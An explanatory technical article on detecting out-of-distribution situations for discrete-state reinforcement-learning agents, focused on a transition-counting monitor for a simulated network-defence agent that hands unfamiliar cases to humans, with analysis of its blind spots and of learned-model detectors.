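# Detecting unfamiliar situations for reinforcement-learning agents with discrete states and actions, and deciding when to hand control to a human

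## Reinforcement-learning agents and unfamiliar situations

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens, and over many attempts learns to favour the actions that bring more reward. Researchers have applied it to robots, nuclear fusion and the defence of computer networks. They usually train agents in a simulator, because mistakes on a live network have real consequences. But a simulator includes only what its builders thought to include, so a deployed agent may eventually encounter a situation its training didn't cover. By default, it will keep choosing actions as if nothing had changed.

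A situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is not of the kind the agent met in training, and in-distribution otherwise. OOD detection is the attempt to notice unfamiliar situations while the agent is running. The detector is often a separate program, called a monitor, that watches the agent step by step and raises an alarm when a step looks unfamiliar. Depending on its design, the system can then take some cautious action by itself or hand control to a human.

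Much of the published work assumes an agent whose inputs are continuous quantities such as positions and speeds. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024) instead presents a monitor for agents whose states and actions come from a finite list. They tested it on an agent that defends a simulated factory network. Their stated aim is to catch situations the agent cannot handle and pass them to human experts.

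### States, actions and transitions

As an example, a robot moves on a floor of sixteen tiles, arranged four by four and numbered row by row from 1 in the top left corner to 16 in the bottom right, where there is a charger. The state is the tile under the robot, and the actions are moving up, down, left and right. The robot loses one point for each move and earns ten for reaching the charger, and these points are the reward. An episode is one run from tile 1 until the robot reaches the charger or has made fifty moves. The floor is a little slippery, so a move works nine times in ten, and otherwise the robot stays where it is.

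A transition is one step of experience, made up of a state, the action taken in it, and the state that followed. It is usually written (s, a) → s′. For example, the robot moves right from tile 2 and arrives on tile 3. A policy is the rule for choosing actions, and for each state it gives either a single action or a probability for each possible action. After enough episodes, the robot might have the policy "go right along the top row, then down the side".

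The formal version of this set-up is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts: the set of states S, the set of actions A, the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For tile 2 and "right", T gives 0.9 to tile 3 and 0.1 to tile 2. The word "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and the robot's earlier route makes no difference. The best value obtainable from a state satisfies

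V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states. In words, the value of a tile is the reward for the best move from it plus the discounted value of wherever that move is likely to lead.

In most reinforcement learning, the agent is not given T and only experiences samples from it, one transition at a time. Because the equation includes T, a policy that was best under one set of transition probabilities can be poor under another, which causes most of the problems with unfamiliar situations.

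Often the agent cannot see the state either. If the robot's sensor reports only the row, for example, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds a set of observations and a probability for each observation given the true state and the last action. A good decision then depends on the whole history of observations and actions. A belief state summarizes that history by giving a probability for every state the environment might be in. The robot's belief state has sixteen numbers, while one for a computer network has many more.

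### The example network

Samaddar and colleagues used CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition scenario that runs on a simulator called CybORG. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes it in detail. The scenario simulates a factory network with 13 machines in three subnets. The user subnet has five ordinary hosts, the enterprise subnet has three servers and the machine the defender works from, and the operational subnet has three hosts and the operational server, which the factory depends on.

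The attacker begins with a foothold on one user host, which the defender cannot remove. To get further, it must discover the machines on a subnet, find out which services a machine runs, exploit one of those services, and escalate its access to administrator (root) rights. With root access to the operational server, it can disrupt the service there. At every time step, the defender loses 0.1 points for each compromised user host, 1 point for each compromised server, and 10 points if the attacker disrupts the operational server. The defender also loses 1 point each time it restores a machine to a clean state, because this interrupts legitimate work. The best possible score is therefore zero. In the competition, episodes lasted 30, 50 or 100 steps.

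Two scripts play the attacker. B_line has prior knowledge of the network and takes the shortest path to the operational server. Meander lacks this knowledge and tries to gain privileged access to every machine in one subnet before moving to the next. A third script, Sleep, does nothing, which tests whether a defender can recognise that there is no attack. Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, added RedSwitch, which starts as Meander and switches to B_line after a random number of steps. The same work produced the defender that Samaddar and colleagues later monitored. This defender is a behaviour tree, a branching control program, in which some branches call trained policies. One branch chooses the policy to suit the attacker's apparent strategy.

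The defender observes a string of 52 bits, four for each machine. Nyberg and Johnson (2024), in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*, explain that two of the four encode the activity seen on the machine and two encode the level of access the attacker seems to have. They also account for the defender's 145 actions. Sleep and Monitor need no target, while eleven other commands (Analyse, Remove, Restore and eight kinds of decoy service) each apply to any of 13 machines, which gives 2 + 13 × 11 = 145. The challenge's documentation and Samaddar and colleagues list only seven decoys, but seven would give 132 actions, so the eight in the code must be correct.

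Those 52 bits leave out much of what happens. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) models the scenario as a POMDP with on the order of 10^39 hidden states, even though it includes only 11 machines. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that if the attacker takes over a machine and the defender cleans it within the same step, the observation at the end of the step can look the same as if nothing had happened. The two papers also disagree on the order of moves, with the defender acting first in Le and Stadler's description and the attacker acting first in that of Bates and colleagues.

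Other events go undetected because of simulator bugs. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) reports and fixes several faults in the original simulator, including one that made it detect exploits on certain machines much less often than it should have. Samaddar and colleagues cite the original release. A monitor trained on a faulty simulator will learn the faults as normal behaviour, and could well raise alarms on a network where the sensors work properly.

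Samaddar and colleagues call their system a POMDP but use a single symbol for "states or observations", and their monitor records observations. The same 52-bit observation can come from a clean network or from one with an undetected intruder, and what happens next differs between the two. The frequency with which one observation follows another is therefore an average over hidden states. That average depends on which attacker was active and how the defender had been acting, so it can drift even when the network itself has not changed.

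### What "discrete" changes

Discrete states come from a list, so a detector can count how often each one occurred in training. This doesn't work for continuous readings, because a speed measured to six decimal places may never repeat. But continuous readings have distances between them, which a list alone doesn't provide. A speed of 3.01 is close to a speed of 3.00, for example, so a detector can measure how far a new reading lies from the old ones.

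Bit strings have no such natural distance. The guide to the repaired simulator, which Ecosyste.ms' *cyborg_plus_plus* page reproduces, lists the only five patterns that a machine's four bits can take:

| Pattern | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0000 | No activity detected |
| 1000 | Scan detected |
| 1011 | Exploit detected in the previous turn |
| 0011 | Exploit detected in earlier turns |
| 0010 | Defender has tried to remove the attacker |

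The patterns 1011 and 0011 differ by one bit, and the only change is that the information in 0011 is one turn older. The patterns 0011 and 0010 also differ by one bit, but 0011 records a break-in and 0010 records an attempted fix, whether or not it worked. Position also matters, because the same four bits mean a nuisance on a user host and a near-disaster on the operational server. A designer can define a distance, such as the number of machines whose pattern has changed, but that distance is the designer's assumption and does not come from the data.

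Fifty-two bits allow about 4.5 quadrillion strings, but with five patterns for each of 13 machines, there are only about 1.2 billion possible states. Samaddar and colleagues observed that only a small subset of these is reachable, which makes counting workable. However, a state missing from the training log has a count of zero, and without a measure of distance between states, a counting method cannot use similar states to make an estimate for it.

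### Why a trained policy gives no warning

A policy is a function, so it returns an output for any input of the right shape, even a state the agent has never encountered. If the policy is a table, the row for a state that never came up in training still holds its initial values. If it is a neural network, the final layer typically assigns the available actions probabilities that sum to one. The example has 145 actions, and none of them calls a human. The agent does not learn to abstain because nothing in the training objective rewards it.

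Researchers have tried to detect unfamiliar situations from the agent's own outputs, using measures such as how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions and how much estimates of a state's value vary. Both measures can mislead. A policy may spread its probability evenly because several actions are equally good, as when a quiet computer network makes Sleep and Monitor equally harmless. A neural network can also put nearly all its probability on one action in a state it has never encountered, because of how it extrapolates.

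The harder case is a familiar state in an environment that has changed. The robot on tile 2 gets the same input as before, so its policy assigns the same probabilities to its actions. The change affects what happens after the move, and the policy's output contains no information about that. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) attributes this problem to an assumption built into learning, that the training environment represents the one in which the agent will work.

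Reward is not much help either. In the simulator, it depends on which machines the attacker actually controls. Nobody has that information on a live network, and a monitor would be mostly unnecessary if they did.

### Three kinds of out-of-distribution situation

Researchers have not settled on one definition of "out-of-distribution" for reinforcement learning, and the term covers at least three different troubles.

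The simplest kind of unfamiliar situation is a state the agent has rarely visited, which Prashant and colleagues call state-based OOD. For example, the robot that learned to run along the top row and down the side may have stood on tile 13, in the bottom left corner, only twice. The agent has little experience of that tile, even though the floor there is the same as everywhere else.

In a changed environment, the transition probabilities have shifted, though the states may all be familiar. For example, a robot may start sliding two tiles at a time after the floor is waxed. Prashant and colleagues call this environment-based OOD. In network defence, the most important example is a new attacker. The defender experiences the attacker's script as part of T, so replacing Meander with B_line changes the environment even though the machines and cables stay the same. An attacker may also acquire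 new abilities. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) extended the scenario with an attack that floods a machine's services and a stealthy exploit that the defender detects 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary exploit.

The remaining kind of unfamiliar situation is a corrupted observation, where the environment behaves as before but the agent receives wrong information about it. For example, the robot's sensor might stick and report tile 3 wherever the robot is. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, call these sensory anomalies and distinguish them from semantic anomalies, which alter the dynamics. They note that corruption can turn an MDP into a POMDP, since an agent that used to see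 the state may now see only part of it. They also stress that real faults persist. Unlike random noise, dirt on a camera lens makes a run of readings wrong in the same way.

These categories can overlap in practice. The stealthy exploit could count as a changed environment, because the attacker can do something new, or as a corrupted observation, because one of the defender's sensors now detects almost nothing. A monitor that receives only observations often cannot distinguish the two. The distinction still matters to whoever answers the alarm, because they can repair a broken sensor but need a new policy to deal with a new attacker.

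Definitions of an OOD transition also differ. Samaddar and colleagues call a transition OOD if its probability in the training data falls below a chosen threshold, while Prashant and colleagues call it OOD if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training. Suppose the floor gets worse and the robot now stays put half the time instead of one time in ten. This is OOD under the second definition, but not under the first with any threshold below 0.1, because staying put was already common enough in training. Only its frequency has changed, and detecting that takes many steps. The practical test that Prashant and colleagues propose comes closer to the first definition, because it also checks whether the transition just observed was unlikely.

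### Ignorance and chance

Epistemic uncertainty, one of two kinds of uncertainty an agent can have about what comes next, is a lack of knowledge that more data would remove. According to the simulator guide, the attacker B_line goes straight for the operational server and never touches the three operational hosts beside it. A defender trained only against B_line therefore has no experience of an attack on those hosts. Episodes against another attacker, Meander, could provide that experience if Meander reached them.

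Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, and more data does not reduce it. For most exploits, the same guide puts the probability of detection at 95%. After a million episodes the defender may know that figure very precisely, but it will still miss about one in twenty of these exploits.

An observer can easily confuse randomness with unfamiliarity, because both produce surprising steps. A missed exploit followed by a sudden sign of deeper access may be rare in the training log even though the simulator should sometimes produce it. If a monitor treats every such surprise as unfamiliar, some of its alarms will be due to chance. Prashant and colleagues nonetheless count states with highly random outcomes as OOD, arguing that a policy cannot be relied on where its actions barely affect the result. This is reasonable for an agent that can avoid such states, but less convincing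 when the alarm calls a human, who cannot predict the random outcomes either.

### Two meanings of "probabilistic neural network"

The term "probabilistic neural network" refers to two different kinds of model. The older is Donald Specht's network, which stores its training examples in a "pattern layer" and estimates probabilities by comparing each new input with them. Samaddar and colleagues use a version of this network that stores one entry for each transition in the training data.

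The other is an ordinary deep network that outputs a probability distribution over the next state, given the current state and action. It stores only its trained weights, not examples. Nasvytis and colleagues describe a leading detector of this type as a "Probabilistic Deep Neural Network Ensemble". An ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same task.

Specht's network and the deep network both assign probabilities to the next state, so readers can easily confuse them. They fail differently, however, because Specht's network makes no prediction for an input that resembles none of its stored examples, while the deep network returns a distribution for any input, much as a policy does. Reserving "probabilistic neural network" (PNN) for Specht's design and calling the other a probabilistic dynamics model helps avoid confusion.

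## Building a monitor by counting transitions

### Specht's network

Specht's network was originally a tool for classification, the task of assigning an input to one of several categories. *Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Specht, 1990) presented it as a fast alternative to the neural networks of the time, which were trained through many small adjustments.

To classify an input x, the network estimates how densely the training examples of each category cluster around x. For category A the estimate is

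f_A(x) = 1 / ((2π)^(p/2) σ^p) × (1/m) Σ exp( −‖x − x_i‖² / 2σ² ),

where the sum runs over the m training examples x_i of category A, p is the number of measurements in each example, and ‖x − x_i‖ is the distance between the input and the example. The exponential is called the kernel. It equals 1 when the input matches a stored example exactly, and it falls towards 0 as the two move apart. The smoothing parameter σ sets how quickly it falls. With a small σ only near-identical examples count, while a very large σ blurs all the examples into a single hump. Specht found the choice forgiving in practice. In a test on electrocardiograms, with 249 training examples and 63 test cases, accuracy peaked for σ between 4 and 6, and anything from 3 to 10 did nearly as well.

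Four layers of simple units carry out the calculation. The input units pass the measurements to every pattern unit. Each pattern unit holds one training example and computes the kernel between that example and the input. Each summation unit adds the results for one category. The decision units weight these sums by how common each category is and how serious a mistake would be. They then pick the category with the larger result.

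Training copies each example into its own pattern unit, so it takes a single pass through the data. Specht reports a comparison on matching 113 reports of signal emitters to ships' hulls. The PNN was right 85% of the time after nine seconds on a desktop computer, while an ordinary neural network was right 82% of the time after a weekend on a much larger machine. But the PNN must store the whole training set and compare every new input with all of it.

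Specht also pointed out that the sums are useful without the decision layer. Dividing each weighted sum by the total of the weighted sums gives the probability of each category. Specht proposed using the largest sum to measure how reliable the decision is, because it reflects how many training examples lie near the input. An input unlike anything in training produces sums close to zero, so the 1990 design already included a simple test for unfamiliar inputs.

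### From classifier to monitor

Samaddar and colleagues turned the classifier into a monitor by treating each possible next state as a category. Given the current state and the defender's action, the monitor outputs a probability for each possible next state.

They first collected data by running the simulator with the defender's policy and the attacker's script fixed, and recording every transition. They ran 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each attacker, B_line and Meander, which gave a million transitions per attacker. Each dataset took almost 27 hours to collect on a machine with 16 processors, or roughly ten simulated steps a second. A faster simulator would shorten this. Bates and colleagues, for example, ran their experiments on MiniCAGE, a faster version of the scenario with the same layout, attackers, observations and actions.

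They then labelled every distinct state in the data and built a PNN from the labelled transitions. The pattern layer has one entry per recorded transition, a million in all, and the output layer has one unit per distinct state. There is no decision layer, because a monitor uses the probabilities themselves rather than a single best guess. Building the PNNs took almost four minutes.

There is one PNN for each attacker. The Meander data shared some states with the B_line data but was much more varied, because Meander behaves more randomly. Separate PNNs probably also make a change of attacker easier to notice, because in a pooled PNN, a transition typical of B_line would count as familiar even while the defender was using its policy against Meander.

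While the agent runs, the monitor checks each step just after it happens. It looks up the previous state and the action taken, and the PNN returns the next states that followed this pair in training, each with its probability. If the actual new state is among them and its probability exceeds the threshold ρ, the step counts as in-distribution. Otherwise the monitor raises an alarm. Samaddar and colleagues settled on ρ = 0 after trying several values, so in most of their experiments an alarm means that the transition does not appear in the training log.

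Anyone reimplementing the method should follow the algorithm rather than the formal definition printed with it. The definition calls a transition OOD if its probability is less than ρ, so at ρ = 0 a monitor built from it would never raise an alarm. The algorithm accepts a step only if its probability is greater than ρ, so at ρ = 0 it still flags transitions with zero probability.

### The equivalent table of counts

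This version of the PNN effectively drops Specht's kernel. A pattern entry becomes active only if its state and action match the input exactly, so it contributes either 1 or 0. The match has to be exact because the states are only labels, so state 17 is no more similar to state 18 than to state 900.

Adding up the active entries that led to a particular next state s′ gives the number of times the whole transition occurred. Adding up all the active entries gives the number of times the state and action occurred together. The probability is therefore

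P(s′ | s, a) = count(s, a, s′) / count(s, a).

This is a table of counts, so it doesn't need a neural network. A program can fill it in one pass through the log, storing only the combinations that occurred. It can also look up a pair directly instead of comparing it with a million entries, which avoids the run-time computation that worried Specht.

Suppose one user host shows a scan and the defender chooses Monitor. In this invented example, the training log contains that state-action pair 200 times.

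| Next observation | Times recorded | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit detected on the same host | 150 | 0.75 |
| Scan detected on another host | 40 | 0.20 |
| No new activity | 10 | 0.05 |
| Exploit detected on an enterprise server | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of zero, only the exploit on the enterprise server triggers an alarm. With a threshold of 0.1, the quiet outcome triggers one too, although it happened ten times in training.

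An estimated probability of zero is stronger evidence that a transition is rare when it is based on more visits to the state-action pair. If the transition never happened in 200 independent visits, the upper limit on its true probability is 1.5% at 95% confidence, but if it never happened in five visits, the limit is 45%. The monitor treats the two cases alike. It also assigns a probability of 1 to the only recorded next state of a pair that occurred once in training. Storing count(s, a) with each probability and including it in the alarm would let whoever responds judge how much evidence there is.

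The monitor also raises an alarm when the pair itself is missing from the log. The formula then becomes zero divided by zero, and the list of predicted states is empty, so the new state cannot be on it. As a result, a single visit to an unrecorded state normally causes two alarms, one on arrival and one on the next step, even if that step leads back to a familiar state. Samaddar and colleagues' algorithm checks for a missing pair only after the defender acts. Checking beforehand would sometimes give a warning one step earlier.

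It is not entirely clear which probability they compared with the threshold. They describe the PNN's probabilities as conditional on the previous state and action, which gives the formula above. But their definition refers to "the probability of occurrence of this transition in the training data", which could mean the transition's share of the whole log. In the example, the quiet outcome has a conditional probability of 0.05, but its share of a million transitions is only 0.00001.

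The share of the log seems the more likely reading for their threshold experiments. They justify the threshold by saying that a transition seen many times deserves more confidence than a rare one, but a conditional probability does not measure how often a transition was seen. Their results also support this reading, since a threshold of only 0.00001 triggered an alarm in most episodes. Under the conditional reading, a recorded transition could score that low only if its state and action had occurred together at least 100,000 times. At a threshold of zero, both readings flag exactly the transitions that never occurred.

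### What a kernel over differing bits would add

With exact matching, the monitor cannot use data from similar states to assess a given state. Specht's original design could, and it doesn't need continuous inputs. For strings of bits, one of the kernels in Specht's paper depends only on the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ. If d bits differ, the kernel is exp(−d/λ), where λ acts as the smoothing parameter.

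This illustration goes beyond what Samaddar and colleagues tried. Suppose the log also contains a state that differs by one bit from the state in the example pair. The defender chose Monitor there 50 times, and each time the next observation was an exploit on the enterprise server. With λ = 1, each of those visits counts as exp(−1), or about 0.37 of a visit, so together they add 18.4 to the original 200.

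| Next observation | Exact matching | Kernel, λ = 1 | Kernel, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit detected on the same host | 0.750 | 0.687 | 0.747 |
| Scan detected on another host | 0.200 | 0.183 | 0.199 |
| No new activity | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.050 |
| Exploit detected on an enterprise server | 0 | 0.084 | 0.005 |

The kernel replaces the zero with an estimate, and would do the same for a pair that never occurred in training. But a threshold of zero no longer works. Because exp(−d/λ) is always positive, any next state that ever followed Monitor, from any starting state, now has a probability above zero. The designer has to choose a positive threshold, and the right value depends on λ.

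The estimated probabilities can also be misleading when no stored state is close to the current one. Suppose every recorded use of the action was in a state that differs from the current one by 20 bits. With λ = 1, each visit then counts as about two billionths of a visit, but after division the probabilities still add up to 1 and look as well founded as any others. The monitor therefore has to check the total before dividing by it, which amounts to Specht's test of reliability.

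A one-bit difference is also a poor sign of similarity in this scenario, as the patterns for an earlier break-in and an attempted removal show. In the illustration, the differing bit may be what made an exploit on the enterprise server possible. If so, the estimate of 0.084 is wrong and the original zero was more accurate.

### Why counting is feasible here

Counting works only if most steps in deployment repeat steps from training. This seems unlikely for the example network, which has about 1.2 billion possible observations and 145 actions. These make some 177 billion observation-action pairs, and a million transitions can cover at most one in 177,000 of them.

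This works because a scripted attacker and a trained defender keep to a small number of routes. The defender tends to choose the same few actions in a given state, and the attacker has to go through the stages of an attack in order. When Samaddar and colleagues ran new episodes against the attacker used in training, few of them contained a transition missing from the log.

B_line is especially predictable. In *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to infer the attacker's hidden action from two successive observations and the defender's action. The networks identified the action and its target machine about 95% of the time for B_line and 78% for Meander, mainly because Meander chooses its targets at random. This randomness also spreads Meander's million transitions over more states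 than B_line's million, so the Meander table has less data about each state.

### Where one-step counting fails

The most obvious difficulty is large state spaces. The whole 52-bit string has to match, so harmless activity on one machine is enough to make the whole network's state new. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) includes such activity in its model of the scenario, where the defender's observations depend on both the attacker and the number of clients requesting services. If ordinary traffic could switch each of the 13 machines between two patterns independently, a single underlying situation would appear as 2^13, or 8,192, different observations. With 26 machines, the number would be about 67 million.

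A designer could keep a separate table for each machine, which needs far less data because each machine has only five patterns. But separate tables don't capture the connections between machines. An exploit on the operational server would look normal if that server had been exploited in training, even if no sign of an attacker had appeared in the enterprise subnet first.

A new defence policy also makes the table unreliable, even if the attacker and the machines stay the same. A retrained defender may take actions that the old one never took in a given state, and each of these causes an alarm. The results of familiar actions can change too, because they depend on earlier actions that the 52 bits don't record.

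In Le and Stadler's model, for example, an exploit fails if it targets a decoy service, and restoring a machine removes its decoys. The observation does not include which decoys are in place, so what tends to follow a given observation and action depends on whether the policy sets them up early. Similarly, the model's Remove command works only if the attacker has user-level access, but the observation straight afterwards is the same whether it worked or not. What happens next depends on whether the attacker is still there, and therefore on how quickly the policy tends to respond to a break-in.

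Each new policy therefore needs a new dataset, and producing one took 27 hours per attacker in the original set-up. This is a serious problem for defenders that keep adapting. Potteiger and colleagues, for instance, retrained a defender to cope with new kinds of attack, and a monitor built for the old version would not have been valid for the new one.

A monitor that checks one step at a time can also miss familiar steps in an unfamiliar order. On the slippery floor, the robot stays where it is one time in ten. If a wheel jams, the robot might stay put ten times in a row, which should happen by chance only once in ten billion runs of ten steps. But each step has a probability of 0.1, so a monitor with a threshold below 0.1 never raises an alarm. An attacker that kept repeating a familiar scan could go unnoticed for the same reason.

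One-step probabilities would be enough if the monitor had the full state. Hammar and colleagues prove that, in their model, the full state consists of each machine's intrusion, service and decoy status, the number of clients, the attacker's last action and the attacker's strategy. The defender cannot observe the intrusion status, the attacker's action or the strategy. Counting sequences of two or three steps would recover some of this information, but the number of possible sequences grows so quickly with length that most counts would be zero or one.

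A belief state is another way to use the history. Le and Stadler approximate it with a particle filter, which keeps a set of simulated networks consistent with the observations so far. At each step, the filter picks simulated networks at random, applies the defender's action to them, and keeps the results that produce the observation the defender actually received. The share it keeps estimates how likely that observation was, given the history, so a very low share could serve as an alarm. Le and Stadler used the filter only to help choose actions. As a monitor, it would need a good simulator, including a model of the attacker, and would be much slower than looking up a count.

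Changes that don't affect the observations are the hardest to detect. Potteiger and colleagues added a stealthy exploit that the defender detects only 10% of the time, and it is probably one of these changes. They did not test the counting monitor against it, so we have to infer its likely effect on the monitor from how the table works.

In Le and Stadler's model, an undetected exploit produces the same observation as a scan. Ordinary exploits go undetected 5% of the time, so a long training log will contain many such transitions. If the attacker switches to the stealthy exploit, 90% of attempts will produce a transition that looks like an undetected ordinary exploit. If that transition is already in the log, a monitor with a threshold of zero will not flag it.

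The blind spot should be largest where training data is most plentiful. If the log contains 200 ordinary exploits from a given state and action, it almost certainly includes at least one that went undetected. With only ten, the chance is about 40%, and without a recorded miss, the first stealthy exploit would trigger an alarm. On a well-recorded route with three exploits, all three would go undetected 73% of the time if they were stealthy, compared with once in 8,000 attempts if they were ordinary.

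Potteiger and colleagues trained an attacker against KEEP, a strong existing defender. Using only the original actions, the attacker never disrupted the operational server. With the stealthy exploit, it disrupted the server in 71% of time steps, and KEEP's average score was −757.5, compared with −14.9 against B_line.

The monitor might still raise an alarm eventually. With the stealthy exploit, more scans would occur without a detected exploit following them, and a method that tracked frequencies over many steps could detect the increase. The defender would also detect an occasional stealthy exploit. If it detected one on the operational server with no earlier signs of an attack, the transition would probably be missing from the table. But by then, the attacker would only need to escalate its access before it could disrupt the server.

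## Using a learned model where counts run out

If a state is missing from the training log, a table of counts has no estimate for it. On a large computer network with ordinary traffic, most states could be missing. A neural network trained on the same log can still give an estimate, because it learns patterns that many states share. It might learn that a scan of one machine often leads to an exploit on that machine, whatever is happening on the other twelve. But it gives an estimate for every input, even when nothing in the log supports that estimate.

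Researchers have built several kinds of detector on such networks, mostly for games and simulated robots. A detector's inputs largely determine what it can detect. For example, a detector that uses only the current state cannot detect a change in what happens next.

### Uncertainty in the agent's own outputs

According to Nasvytis and colleagues, the first practical detector for reinforcement learning relied on the agent's own uncertainty. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for agents that learn a Q-function. Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Their network produces ten such estimates from ten output units, which share the layers below. In one version, each output unit learned from its own random selection of about 70% of the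 data. The anomaly score is the variance of the ten estimates,

U(s, a) = (1/10) Σ (Q_k(s, a) − Q̄(s, a))²,

where Q̄ is their average. Training pulls the estimates together in situations the agent practises, and elsewhere nothing forces them to agree.

One of their tests used a small grid with two rooms. During training, the agent started on the left and the goal was on the right. They then moved the start to the right and the goal to the left, one column at a time. The variance was clearly higher in the most altered layout than in the original. They also tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network and measures how much its output varies, but this didn't distinguish the two layouts.

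Moving the goal creates unfamiliar states, but every move still works as before. On a waxed floor, U misses the change at first, as the policy's own output does, and can rise only if the robot later slides somewhere it has rarely been. However, U could warn of unfamiliar states earlier than detectors that check each transition. Prashant and colleagues point out that a state's value includes the values of the states after it, so uncertainty about a later state spreads back to earlier ones. A robot heading for a badly explored corner could therefore trigger an alarm before it gets there.

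Some agents learn a policy without a Q-function. For these, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, proposed the entropy of the policy as the score:

H(π(s)) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s).

Entropy is zero if the policy gives one action all the probability, and it reaches log 145, or about 4.98, if 145 actions are equally likely (all logarithms here are natural). The idea was that training lowers the entropy in familiar states. This was tested in CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, using AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar state scores higher than a random familiar one. The entropy of the fully trained policies gave an AUROC of between 0.52 and 0.76. The same policies after a single training update did better, at 0.71 to 0.78. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea, because one update gives the entropy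 little time to fall.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the inside of the policy network instead. Its last hidden layer turns each state into a list of numbers, f(s). For each action c, they collected the states in which the agent chose that action and fitted a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c. The score is the squared distance to the nearest Gaussian, measured relative to its spread in each direction:

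M(s) = min over c of (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c).

This supplies a distance between bit strings, which have no natural distance of their own. But the network learned these features to choose actions, so a new state may look ordinary if it resembles old ones in the ways that affect the choice. The example defender has 145 actions, and it probably takes some of them too rarely for a Gaussian fitted to them to be reliable. Like the other scores in this group, M(s) does not help detect the waxed floor.

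### Comparing a prediction with what happened

To detect changed dynamics in a familiar state, a monitor has to predict the next state and compare the prediction with the outcome. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, did this with an ensemble they call PEDM, for Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model. It consists of five networks. Each takes the current state and action and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every feature of the next state. For one feature, the training loss is

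(log σ²)/2 + (s′ − μ)²/(2σ²), plus a constant.

A network can shrink the second term by predicting a large variance, but this increases the first. The total is lowest when the predicted variance matches the actual randomness, so the networks learn how much randomness to expect in each situation. Each network starts from different weights and trains on its own resampled version of the data.

When the agent acts, the monitor draws 200 possible next states from each network, 1,000 in all. It computes the mean squared error, across features, between each one and the state that actually followed, and uses the smallest of the 1,000 errors as the anomaly score. Haider and colleagues also tried the mean, median and maximum, but the minimum worked best. They argue that a transition should count as normal if even one of the predicted outcomes is right.

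Checking the effects of actions can reveal changes that checking states alone would miss. In one task, balancing a pole on a cart, the agent compensated for strong disturbances so well that its reward barely fell and it stayed among familiar states. Detectors that only looked for unusual states mostly missed the disturbances. PEDM detected them because the effects of the agent's actions didn't match the model's predictions.

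PEDM could not detect changes of about 1% in quantities such as body mass, and it did poorly on slow sensor drift in several tasks. Haider and colleagues consider this tolerable because such small changes hardly affected the agent's reward. That is fair for a robot arm, but in network defence a skilled attacker would try to make the attack look like a small change for as long as possible.

### Why disagreement alone is not enough

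A simpler score is how much the ensemble's members disagree. Disagreement can reveal unfamiliar states but not a changed environment, because it is calculated from the current state and action alone. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) note in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that one such detector never checks the predictions against the next state.

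Suppose five models have learned the robot's original floor. For the action "right" from tile 2, they predict tile 3 with probabilities of 0.89, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91. The floor is then waxed, and the robot slides on to tile 4. The five models still receive the same input, so their predictions don't change and agree as closely as before. More training on the old floor would bring these wrong predictions even closer together.

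Haider and colleagues tried a related score, the variance of all the sampled next states, but it did no better than chance in two of their four robot tasks. They suspect that the members often made the same mistake and all predicted a low variance. The score also includes the variance that each member predicts, so a state with random outcomes scores high even if the agent has visited it thousands of times.

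Disagreement can still flag an unfamiliar state when prediction error does not. If the robot strays to tile 13, where the floor is the same as everywhere else, a good model predicts its moves correctly and the prediction error stays low, even though the policy may be poor there. Prashant and colleagues conclude that probabilistic dynamics models do not capture this kind of ignorance. That seems too strong, since a network often predicts badly where it has no data, which raises the error, but a monitor that uses this error relies on the model being wrong.

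### Reconstructing the next state

Prashant and colleagues replaced the dynamics model with a conditional variational autoencoder. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses its input into a short code, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the input from the code. Here the input is the next state, s₂, and both parts also receive the current state, s₁. Because the code is short, the pair of networks learns to rebuild the transitions that occur often and does worse on others. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error

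r = (1/d) Σ (s₂,ᵢ − ŝ₂,ᵢ)²,

where ŝ₂ is the rebuilt state and d is its number of features. Five autoencoders each produce an error, and the monitor raises an alarm only if all five errors are too large.

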